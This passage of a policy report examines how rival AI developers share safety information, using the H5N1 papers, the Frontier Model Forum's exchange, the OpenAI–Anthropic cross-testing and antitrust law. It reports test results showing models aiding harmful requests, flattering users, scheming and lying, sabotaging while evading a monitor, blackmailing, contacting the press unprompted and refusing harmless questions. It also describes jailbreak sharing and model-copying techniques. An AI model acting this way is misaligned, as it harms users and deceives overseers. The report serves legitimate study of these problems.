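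The critic also pointed out that one might want information to pass from reckless companies to careful ones but not the other way. A voluntary rule could do the opposite, because the companies most willing to follow it may be the most careful. The critic raised a possible counterargument, that more sharing would reduce investment by making research secrets less valuable, but didn't put much trust in it. Nobody in the exchange had measured the speed-up, although the critic suggested that its size might be the main point in dispute.

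### The bird flu papers

In 2011 and 2012, biologists and the US government tried to publish conclusions without methods. Two US-funded research groups, in Wisconsin and Rotterdam, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but it is often fatal to those who catch it. The groups submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science*, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), its expert panel on research that could be misused, whether the journals should publish them.

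The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before. It thought the conclusion was important because scientists hadn't known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. It also wanted the government to create a secure way to give the details to people who needed them. The government said it was working on this, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011).

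The journals agreed in principle to cut details from the papers, but only if such a channel existed, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The details were dangerous, but public health officials also hoped to use them to recognise a threatening strain in the wild, and they couldn't have learned what to look for from the conclusion alone.

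The government never found a workable channel. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress, explain why:

- Under a policy from 1985, the government either classifies research or leaves it open. It had no established category in between.
- Basic research is exempt from export controls, but it loses the exemption if the government reviews it for security before publication. Researchers might then need a licence to share the details with foreign colleagues, even inside the United States.
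- An international agreement links access to flu virus samples with a share in the benefits of research on them. Some countries might have seen restricted results as a breach and stopped sending samples.
- Nobody had settled who would store the details, who would decide which scientists could see them, or what would happen to someone who passed them on.

The US health department eventually concluded that restricted access wasn't feasible for these two papers. It also had no power to stop the journals from printing them.

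In February 2012, a group of experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended publishing both papers in full. The US board met again at the end of March, after the researchers had revised both manuscripts. It heard new information about the virus and a classified security briefing, and learned that the government still had no channel for sharing the details. The board then reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to support publishing the Wisconsin paper in full. The board also voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of the Rotterdam paper after further revision.

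The majority thought the revised papers didn't contain enough information for anyone to misuse them in the near term. It also thought the details could help monitor the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority believed the Rotterdam paper could be misused immediately, and doubted that health agencies could benefit from it soon. Both sides still saw a critical need for a channel for sharing sensitive results with selected people. Gottron and Shea note that the board didn't say how much weight it gave each factor, so we can't tell whether it would have kept to its first recommendation if such a channel had existed. Both journals published their papers later that year, and *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider removing key details from papers in future.

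AI developers would find parts of this easier, because a company owns its elicitation methods, can share them under contract, and has no general duty to publish them. But in the flu case, the people who needed the details were mostly not the people who might misuse them. In the invented example, B is both the company that most needs A's scaffold for its safety tests and the company A wants to keep it from.

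NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) says that authors can change a paper's content, timing or distribution when full publication is too risky. One of its four signs that such a change may be necessary is that misuse would take little further information and only readily available expertise. For a dangerous virus, that sign may be absent because few people have the skills. Rival AI developers already have the expertise, so a partial description of a scaffold would give away more to them than to most other readers.

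## What do rival developers exchange now?

In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement to share some of their safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they belong to. This gives them a secure way to pass sensitive details to selected people, which the panel that advised on the bird flu papers wanted and the US government never set up. The agreement doesn't follow the findings-only rule, because its published terms don't distinguish findings from methods.

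### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' experts and lawyers for about a year to set the scope and legal protections of its information-sharing agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. During that time it also tried a simpler kind of sharing, briefing researchers on work that other members had published, such as OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks (ways to get a model past its safeguards) that Anthropic had described.

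The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that someone could exploit in a model, such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

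These categories sort information by subject. In the invented example, Company A's score of 61% on dangerous tasks would belong in the third category, and the published wording does not exclude the scaffold used to get it.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A jailbreak repository is presumably a collection of working techniques that a recipient can try on its own models, which makes it much closer to an elicitation method than to a finding.

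Companies have good reasons to share jailbreaks before other methods. A jailbreak gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse, but it doesn't make the model better at the work customers pay for. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so the recipient can fix its own safeguards before an attacker finds the weakness. Criminals could use a collection of jailbreaks, so companies have reason to keep it from the public, but not from a competitor with decent security.

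The public can't see what members have shared about capabilities. The progress report gives no example of what they shared, how many items they exchanged, or whether any concerned an unreleased model. It says members may share "information and artifacts" about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, but its examples of what they may share about capabilities mention only information. This may mean that members expected to describe dangerous abilities to one another without handing over the tools that revealed them. Felstead noted in November 2025 that very few details of the exchange were public, and the Forum's later reports have explained the exchange's rules more than its contents.

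The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) also restricts members to using what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving safety evaluations, including automated benchmarks, and generating training data that fixes known safety gaps. If A shared its scaffold under these terms, B could use it to test its own model but couldn't build it into a product.

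If A could trust B to comply, this restriction would solve much of the problem that the findings-only rule addresses. But B's engineers can't forget how the scaffold works when they return to product development, and A would struggle to prove that they had borrowed an idea from it. The restriction is more convincing for jailbreaks, which have few legitimate commercial uses, than for a trained checker that would improve almost any product. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works.

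In February, the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on this. As of September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no further report on the exchange. The page also lists general public advice on testing, including July 2026 guidance on testing models in several languages.

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also released a common scale for jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes scores for how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that ability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity framework, which it was developing with outside partners.

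With a common scale, one company could tell another how serious a jailbreak is without revealing the jailbreak, as the findings-only rule would require. The rating would still depend on the assessors' judgement. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it invited public comments until 21 December 2026.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. In September 2026, they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The September reports describe a plan, so they don't yet show what the three companies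 would exchange.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Felstead argues that two companies working together directly can exchange technical expertise in more depth than through a body like the Forum. In the best public example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already commercially available, and each company used the other's public API. Each also relaxed some of the external filters on its own models that would have blocked parts of the tests.

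The tests mostly measured propensities, meaning what a model tends to do in a given situation rather than the most it can do. For example, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most of the tests, though it refused harmless requests more often. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it agreed with users or praised them too readily.

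OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, so they made few false statements but also gave few useful answers. They scored somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, but after reading the responses to one of the jailbreak tests, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of the apparent gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader.

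OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, designed with the testing organisation Apollo Research, that tempt a model to misbehave and then lie about it. It ran each scenario 100 times per model. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of this behaviour, and there was almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

Both companies warned against precise comparisons because each had built its tests around its own models. OpenAI's staff found many of the difficult prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, then ran the same prompts on Claude. The prompts may therefore miss some of Claude's weaknesses.

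Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with a simple scaffold that it had optimised for Claude. The scaffold described tools in plain text instead of using OpenAI's dedicated system for them, and it didn't preserve the models' private reasoning between turns. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues didn't think this changed their results on misuse or sycophancy much.

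Elicitation mattered more in the test that came closest to measuring a dangerous capability. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one, and a second model watches for suspicious behaviour. Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's. But Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the reasoning that o3 and o4-mini rely on. A year later, OpenAI found that the same flaw had greatly reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

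Under the findings-only rule, developer A tells developer B what A's model did. In this exercise, A tested B's model and told B what it did. This is useful to B because the result is about its own model, and A can keep its tools in-house. For a capability test, though, A's tools have to suit B's model. If they don't, B learns that its model can score at least a certain amount with A's scaffold, which may be less than B could have found by itself.

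Neither company kept its methods entirely private. Anthropic described how a version of Claude Opus 4 held about 1,250 conversations with each model, starting from 250 written scenarios, and how another copy of Claude graded the conversations. It published one of its grading prompts and a long extract from a typical conversation. It had also released the materials for several of the tests, including SHADE-Arena, so other developers could run them.

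OpenAI gave much more detail about some tests than others. For its main jailbreak test, it named the public benchmark it drew on and said it used 60 of the questions, with about 20 variations of each. For a test in which a model acts as a maths tutor and must not reveal the answer, it printed prompts that every model resisted and several that fooled most of them. It described three of the 13 scheming scenarios as examples.

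This much sharing would break the findings-only rule if the rule covered every method of testing. The companies probably had little to lose, because a scenario that tempts a model to lie won't help a rival build a better coding agent. Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and often require expertise with unfamiliar models. They think publishing test materials, and sometimes results, can help more developers with less effort. So for tests of how models behave, Anthropic prefers to share the method and let others produce their own findings.

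### What rivals learn from public reports

Developers learn much of what they know about competitors' models from public documents, mainly system cards, the reports published with new models. System cards rarely describe elicitation in enough detail for a rival to reproduce it.

System cards can still prompt rivals to test for the same problem. Anthropic reported in its Claude 4 system card that the model sometimes took drastic action, such as emailing the press, when it believed its users were doing something very wrong. In the joint exercise, Anthropic then found that OpenAI's models occasionally did similar things. OpenAI listed these whistleblowing tests among the valuable ones that went beyond its usual research.

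Government institutes give rivals another route to findings. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. According to NIST, the US standards agency, they gave their findings to OpenAI first, then published an overview and a technical report. Other developers could read only the published results, so the institutes didn't act as a private channel between competitors. In principle, they could test several companies' models in the same way and tell each company how it compares.

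### Sharing information about copying

Developers have also begun to cooperate against companies that copy their models through distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, usually to give a smaller, cheaper model the abilities of a larger one. Developers routinely distill their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers distillation done without permission and warns that the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

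In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying by Chinese competitors. The Hindustan Times ran the story as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. In February, OpenAI had told Congress that DeepSeek was still extracting results from American models. Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

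These accusations come from the developers, who have an obvious commercial motive. According to the Bloomberg report, US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies have a common interest in stopping it that they lack with elicitation methods, since each of them loses if an outsider cheaply copies any of their models.

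The Forum openly explains the copiers' techniques in its paper. Some copiers ask a model to write out its reasoning on hard problems and then train their own model on the answers. Others give the model a draft argument to correct, or ask it to explain in detail how it grades someone else's work. In the invented example, A's most valuable component was a trained checker that picks the best of ten attempts. The grading technique suggests that a competitor could learn something about judging answers just by questioning a model that does it well.

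The dispute also shows why companies would hesitate to share transcripts, even though transcripts are often the best evidence for a finding. Developers hide their models' full reasoning partly to prevent copying, so they are unlikely to hand over thousands of pages of it to prove a safety claim. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct copying may be fairly simple to stop, but that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, so even ordinary transcripts already have a market price.

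### Do developers hold back safety research for commercial reasons?

Developers may also keep safety research to themselves because it gives them an advantage. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay from 2025, calls this "safety hoarding" and suggests several motives. Being known as the only safe developer could attract corporate customers, and a company with unpublished safety techniques could comply more quickly if regulations tightened. A company might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why its own models don't have it.

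The author is confident that developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confident about why. Writing a good paper takes time, and staff may be too busy to publish everything. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and points in different directions:

- Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its work on existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, described pushback when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks.
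- The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff said that the company was wary of helping competitors or making its own models look bad.
- Two Anthropic researchers told the author that staff are generally free to publish. One of them said in 2023 that the policy was to publish safety research even when it hurt the company commercially, though Anthropic doesn't publish everything.

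Bowman and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, provide firmer evidence that developers withhold work. They say companies like theirs do a significant fraction of the research on testing models' behaviour internally, and publish it late or not at all. This supports the essay's main factual claim but doesn't show that the motive is commercial.

One reader objected that customers care about a supplier's everyday failures but have little reason to care about the small extra catastrophic risk that one supplier creates. If so, companies would gain most from keeping private the techniques that prevent ordinary mistakes. The author replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate, since a model that secretly uses computing power for its own purposes is both a bad product and a warning sign. Another reader noted that methods for supervising very capable models, a large part of developers'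 safety research, also help improve those models. Developers would therefore have a reason to withhold them even under the findings-only rule.

Sharing findings can also bring a developer bad press. One commenter thought the press had punished Anthropic for reporting that Claude sometimes blackmailed people or contacted the authorities in tests. Another thought the criticism was fair because Anthropic seemed to have presented the behaviour as a feature, although its system card had called some of it concerning. A company worried about such coverage might prefer to tell only its competitors, but then the public would learn less.

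Self-driving cars offer a close parallel. In a study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the industry said that companies treat safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and are reluctant to share crash data. Some worried that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how it builds its software. The researchers proposed that companies share knowledge essential to safety and keep competitive design insights private. This resembles the findings-only rule and faces the same difficulty, because the data that would make roads safer also contains clues about the design.

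### Findings, methods and mixtures

| Exchange | What reaches rivals | Finding, method or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities shared through the Forum | Collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses | Mostly method |
| Threats shared through the Forum | Who is attacking models, and how | Mixed |
| Capabilities of concern shared through the Forum | Not public | Unknown, perhaps findings |
| The Forum's public guidance and jailbreak ratings | General advice on testing and a common scale | Method |
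| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint exercise | Results for each other's released models, with some prompts and test materials | Mixed |
| System cards | Scores and the names of some techniques | Mostly finding |
| Government tests of o1 | Published results, after OpenAI had seen them | Mostly finding |
| Information about distillation | Signs of copying and the copiers' techniques | Mixed, mostly other people's methods |

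Developers already share methods that would give a competitor little commercial advantage, including jailbreaks, tests of misbehaviour and the techniques copiers use. Taken literally, the findings-only rule would stop most of this sharing, and their safety tests would probably get worse. In practice, what they share depends more on the information's commercial value, and on who else might misuse it, than on whether it is a finding or a method.

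Public evidence of exchange is weakest for warnings about dangerous abilities in unreleased models, where the findings-only rule could do the most good. The results in system cards and government reports usually come out when a model goes on sale, and by then competitors can test it themselves. Members of the Forum may exchange earlier warnings in private, but none has given a public example. There is also no public sign that any developer in these exchanges has given a rival a new general-purpose elicitation technique. That is consistent with the rule, but companies would keep such techniques private for profit even if nobody had proposed the rule.

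## Does competition law treat findings and methods differently?

Sharing findings about an unreleased model may carry more legal risk than sharing methods, although the findings-only rule's fourth assumption is that sharing findings is less risky. A competitor can learn from a score what a company is about to sell, whereas joint work on a testing technique looks like research, which American law has protected since 1984. Under both American and European law, the main question is whether an exchange would lead the companies to compete less, and neither sorts information into findings and methods.

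### How US law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. In an article on agreements to slow AI development, the American law firm Holland & Knight describes the two tests that courts use.

Some agreements are automatically, or "per se", illegal, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or limit output. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the companies can't defend it by arguing that it did no harm or that they meant well. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. They look at what the agreement does, its history and why the companies adopted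 it.

An agreement that would be illegal by itself may get the gentler test if it is part of a genuine joint project. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives the example of chemical companies that buy from the same suppliers. They automatically break the law if they simply agree on the price they will pay, but they may be able to agree on purchase terms as part of a joint venture.

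Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive price bidding prevented shoddy and dangerous work. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and they don't accept the argument that competition itself is harmful. Companies A and B could therefore defend a joint test by showing that it improves their products or makes testing cheaper, but arguing that slowing AI development is better for the world would do little to help them.

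Companies can also break Section 1 by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price. In another 1978 case, the Supreme Court held that such exchanges aren't automatically illegal, and that courts should consider the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. Later courts have worried most about information that concerns the present or future, identifies particular companies and isn't public, especially in industries with few competitors. An exchange can also be evidence that the companies secretly agreed on something else.

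Competitors that share information through an intermediary may still face antitrust risk. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels fixed room rates through shared software, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Each hotel allegedly gave the software current, private data on prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations. A different appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in August 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) argues that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' private data.

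### What a score for an unreleased model gives away

A score for an unreleased model has most of the features that worry courts. It concerns a future product, it identifies one company, it is secret, and only a few companies build the most advanced models.

Suppose A has publicly promised to add safeguards before it releases any model that scores above 50%, and people in the industry know that the safeguards take about three months to build. In March, A tells B privately that its next model scored 61%. B can work out that A probably won't release the model before June. If B had been hurrying to launch its own model in April, it can now wait until May or drop a planned discount. Customers then wait longer or pay more, even though A and B have promised each other nothing.

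A safety researcher might be glad if B spent an extra month on testing, but a competition lawyer could count the delay as harm to customers. Christiano and his co-authors worried in 2023 that B would instead rush its release. Either way, the finding affects B's commercial plans.

An analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes articles by law firms, makes much the same distinction. It treats exchanges about vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques as similar to ordinary cybersecurity work. It treats discussions of model capabilities, release timing, training investment and technical standards as more likely to raise competition concerns, because they may touch on output, product design and strategy.

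Many findings carry much less risk. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, all the models were already on sale and both companies published their results, so neither learned anything secret about the other's next product. A model's score on questions about pathogens also reveals little about how well it will sell, unless the score crosses a threshold that would delay the model's release.

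### The law on joint research

Congress has given joint research special treatment in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, a law it first passed in 1984 for research alone and extended to production in 1993. The Act defines a joint venture broadly. The companies don't have to set up a new business, and even attempting to make a contract can count. Their purpose can include any of the following:

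- analysing, experimenting on or systematically studying "phenomena or observable facts"
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
- turning scientific or technical findings into prototypes and test models
- collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information

If two rival developers jointly built a scaffold for testing dangerous capabilities, they would have a good argument that they were developing an engineering technique. If they swapped scaffolds they had already built separately, they could argue that they were exchanging research information.

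The Act gives such ventures three protections. First, a court can't treat the venture as automatically illegal. It has to apply the rule of reason and consider all relevant effects on competition, including effects on research and development. The companies get this protection even if they don't tell anyone about the venture.

Companies can also reduce the damages they might owe by notifying the government. Successful antitrust plaintiffs normally receive three times their losses, but after notification they can recover only their actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. Congress described this limit and the clearer use of the rule of reason as ways to promote innovation and strengthen American competitiveness, according to govinfo, the US government's publishing service.

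The third protection lets a venture that wins recover its lawyers' fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. Plaintiffs who win still recover theirs.

To limit the damages, the companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal competition agencies, within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the members and describing the venture's nature and objectives. The government publishes a short notice describing the work in general terms and keeps the rest of the filing confidential. A and B could therefore notify the agencies of a joint scaffold project without publishing the scaffold. They would have to file again within 90 days if a company joined or left.

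The agencies can still sue a venture that has notified them, and a court can still find under the rule of reason that the venture did more harm than good.

The Act also leaves out several kinds of conduct:

- exchanging information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution that the venture doesn't reasonably need
- exchanging information about the members' own production, with the same exception
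- dividing up markets, or restricting what members produce outside the venture
- restricting the sale, licensing or sharing of technology developed outside the venture, or members' other research, unless this is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of proprietary information

These activities aren't necessarily illegal, but the Act doesn't protect them, so companies have to defend them under ordinary antitrust law.

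In 2004, Congress extended similar protections to organisations that develop voluntary standards. These cover only organisations whose procedures are open, balance the different interests, and include due process and appeals. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, which could presumably write a common protocol for elicitation, would have to meet these conditions. Even if it did, the limit on damages wouldn't protect a company that took part directly in setting a standard, stood to benefit from it commercially and broke the law in doing so.

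### Does the law favour methods?

The Act gives some support to reversing the findings-only rule, so that A and B would share their scaffolds and keep their scores private. A joint scaffold fits the Act's definition easily and a release schedule doesn't, but that isn't enough to conclude that they should reverse the rule.

The Act's definition covers findings too, because a score is research information and measuring what a model can do is the study of observable facts. If A and B set up a project to compare their models' dangerous capabilities, they would reasonably need each other's scores, but not each other's release dates, prices or number of waiting customers. The case is harder if A's score would reveal its release date to anyone who has read A's safety framework. A court might then ask whether B needed the score before the launch.

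Sharing methods can also reduce competition. If elicitation techniques make products better, companies compete partly by inventing them. Suppose a trained checker would cost A $10 million to build and would bring in $15 million if only A had it, but $8 million if B had it too. A would build the checker if it could keep it private. If A had promised to share every improvement, it would not build the checker, and customers of both companies would miss out on a better product. Under the Act, courts must consider effects like this in research markets. A court should take this danger more seriously the more strongly the findings-only rule's first assumption holds.

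A is free to decide by itself to keep its scaffold secret, but the findings-only rule creates a legal problem if A and B promise each other not to share elicitation methods. That promise restricts the sharing of technology developed outside their venture, and the Act excludes it unless the companies reasonably need it to protect proprietary information. They might need to stop B from passing on a scaffold that A lent it, but it is harder to see why they would need to stop A from licensing its own scaffold to a third company. Developers who want to follow the rule should therefore agree on which findings to share and let each company decide what to do with its methods.

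No court has ruled on these exchanges between AI developers. The table applies the Act's text and the general principles to some likely cases.

| What A and B do | Main competition concern | Would the research Act help? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish scores for models already on sale | Very little, since anyone can test the models | Hardly needed |
| A tells B privately that an unreleased model crossed a threshold | B learns how strong the model is and perhaps when it will launch | Possibly, if a joint testing project needs the result |
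| A also tells B the launch date | B can plan its own launch and prices around A's | Probably not |
| They build a test scaffold together | They may compete less on techniques that improve products | Probably |
| They promise to keep all other methods secret | They restrict the spread of technology | Only as far as they need it to protect trade secrets |
| They promise to stop training if a test fails | They limit output and research | Probably not |

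Whether sharing findings or sharing methods carries more risk under competition law depends on how sensitive the information is and on what the companies promise to do about it. Neither is always riskier, so the fourth assumption is false as a general claim.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" (coordination short of an agreement) that restrict competition. Mayer Brown reports that in March 2026 the acting head of the European Commission's competition department confirmed that the department can pursue pricing-algorithm cases on evidence of information exchange, without proving a formal agreement.

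Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, even a single exchange of commercially sensitive information can be illegal by its nature, without proof of its effects, if it removes uncertainty about what a competitor will do. The guidelines' examples of such information include prices, production capacity, commercial strategy and future product characteristics that matter to consumers. A score for an unreleased coding agent could plausibly count as a product characteristic, so European law may be stricter than American law about sharing this kind of finding.

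European law can also be more generous to joint research. A regulation that took effect in July 2023 exempts qualifying research agreements from the ban, whereas the American Act only changes the legal test and the damages. But if the partners compete with each other, the exemption applies only when their combined market share is 25% or less at the outset. Two leading developers could easily exceed this, depending on how the authorities define the market. They would then have to show that their agreement's benefits justify it, which may be possible but gives them less certainty.

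The exemption also fits poorly with keeping methods private. It normally requires every partner to have full access to the final results for further research and for commercial use. Partners must sometimes give access to know-how they already had, if the others can't exploit the results without it. If A and B jointly developed a checker, A couldn't keep the finished checker and give B only the scores. The exemption is unavailable if the partners agree to limit their output or to stay out of independent research in unrelated fields.

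The Commission's 2021 decision against German carmakers is probably the closest parallel to the choice between findings and methods. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes harmful gases from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could drive between refills, and they exchanged sensitive information about their plans. Each company therefore knew that the others wouldn't compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

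The Commission told the carmakers that other parts of their cooperation raised no competition concerns, including joint work on AdBlue dosing software. They could therefore develop a technique together but not agree on how well their products would perform, which supports the idea that the law is easier on methods. However, the tank sizes were also technical information, and the Commission objected because the carmakers used them to avoid competing.

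European authorities allow some cooperation on public goals. Mayer Brown's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) contrasts the EU's 2023 guidelines, which recognise that many sustainability agreements fall outside the cartel ban, with American enforcers' suspicion of similar projects. The guidelines have no comparable chapter on AI safety, and the EU's Code of Practice for AI encourages sharing but doesn't override competition law.

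### Missing American guidance

American companies used to have more official advice. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which said the agencies generally wouldn't challenge a research collaboration for its effects on innovation if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar research. If OpenAI and Anthropic had worked together, they could have pointed to Google, Meta and others. A project involving all six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have had more trouble finding three comparable groups outside it.

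The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them, according to an article on Mondaq. They argued that case law had changed and that the guidelines relied on outdated methods. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented.

In 2023, the agencies also withdrew health care guidance that many companies outside medicine used when they exchanged information. It described a legally safe way to survey prices and costs. A third party collected the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic combined figures from at least five providers, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it. If AI developers had followed the same rules, B might have learned that six companies' models averaged 45% on a dangerous-capability test more than three months earlier. Sharing that average would be fairly safe legally, but it would be a poor warning about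 any particular model.

The agencies asked for comments on new collaboration guidance in February 2026, with a deadline of 24 April. They asked which technologies and business models needed advice, giving information sharing as an example. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In 2014, the two agencies issued a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, which differ from information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategy. According to Mondaq, it is a good model for sharing information about AI threats and vulnerabilities, but it doesn't settle how developers may coordinate on capabilities or release timing.

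If the agencies applied the 2014 approach to elicitation, they would probably approve exchanges of jailbreaks, which are mostly methods, and of reports that criminals were using a model to write malicious code, which are findings. They might hesitate over a capability score for next month's model. A statement along these lines would protect much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members already exchange, but it would leave unclear whether they could share the early warnings that the findings-only rule is meant to encourage.

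Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on how the agency views a proposed arrangement. The request has to describe the arrangement, so A and B would do better to present a detailed protocol than a general promise to share safety findings. Courts may find official guidance persuasive, but it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

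As of late November 2026, the agencies don't appear to have issued new guidelines, a review letter or an advisory opinion on AI safety cooperation. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published that month, most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One suggested that a standards organisation could handle the cooperation under existing law. Another warned that if agencies let safety benefits offset a loss of competition, they would invite the same argument for every other social goal.

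### The request for a waiver

This gap in the guidance became a subject of public debate in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow development of their most capable models so that safety work could catch up. He proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would get employee-like access to each company. Next, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Finally, governments would coordinate globally.

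Holland & Knight notes that the first step doesn't require competitors to agree on anything. Amodei recognised that the second step could break antitrust law. He asked the US government to mediate or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

A waiver for conversations could make it safer for A to tell B about a dangerous result, but it wouldn't necessarily let them agree on how to respond. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Much of the public dispute concerns this request, so an official who opposes it might still accept an exchange of test results.

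Ferguson was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulation and an exemption. He said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning established companies might use it to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor as FTC chair, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or untested products and contained no exception for AI.

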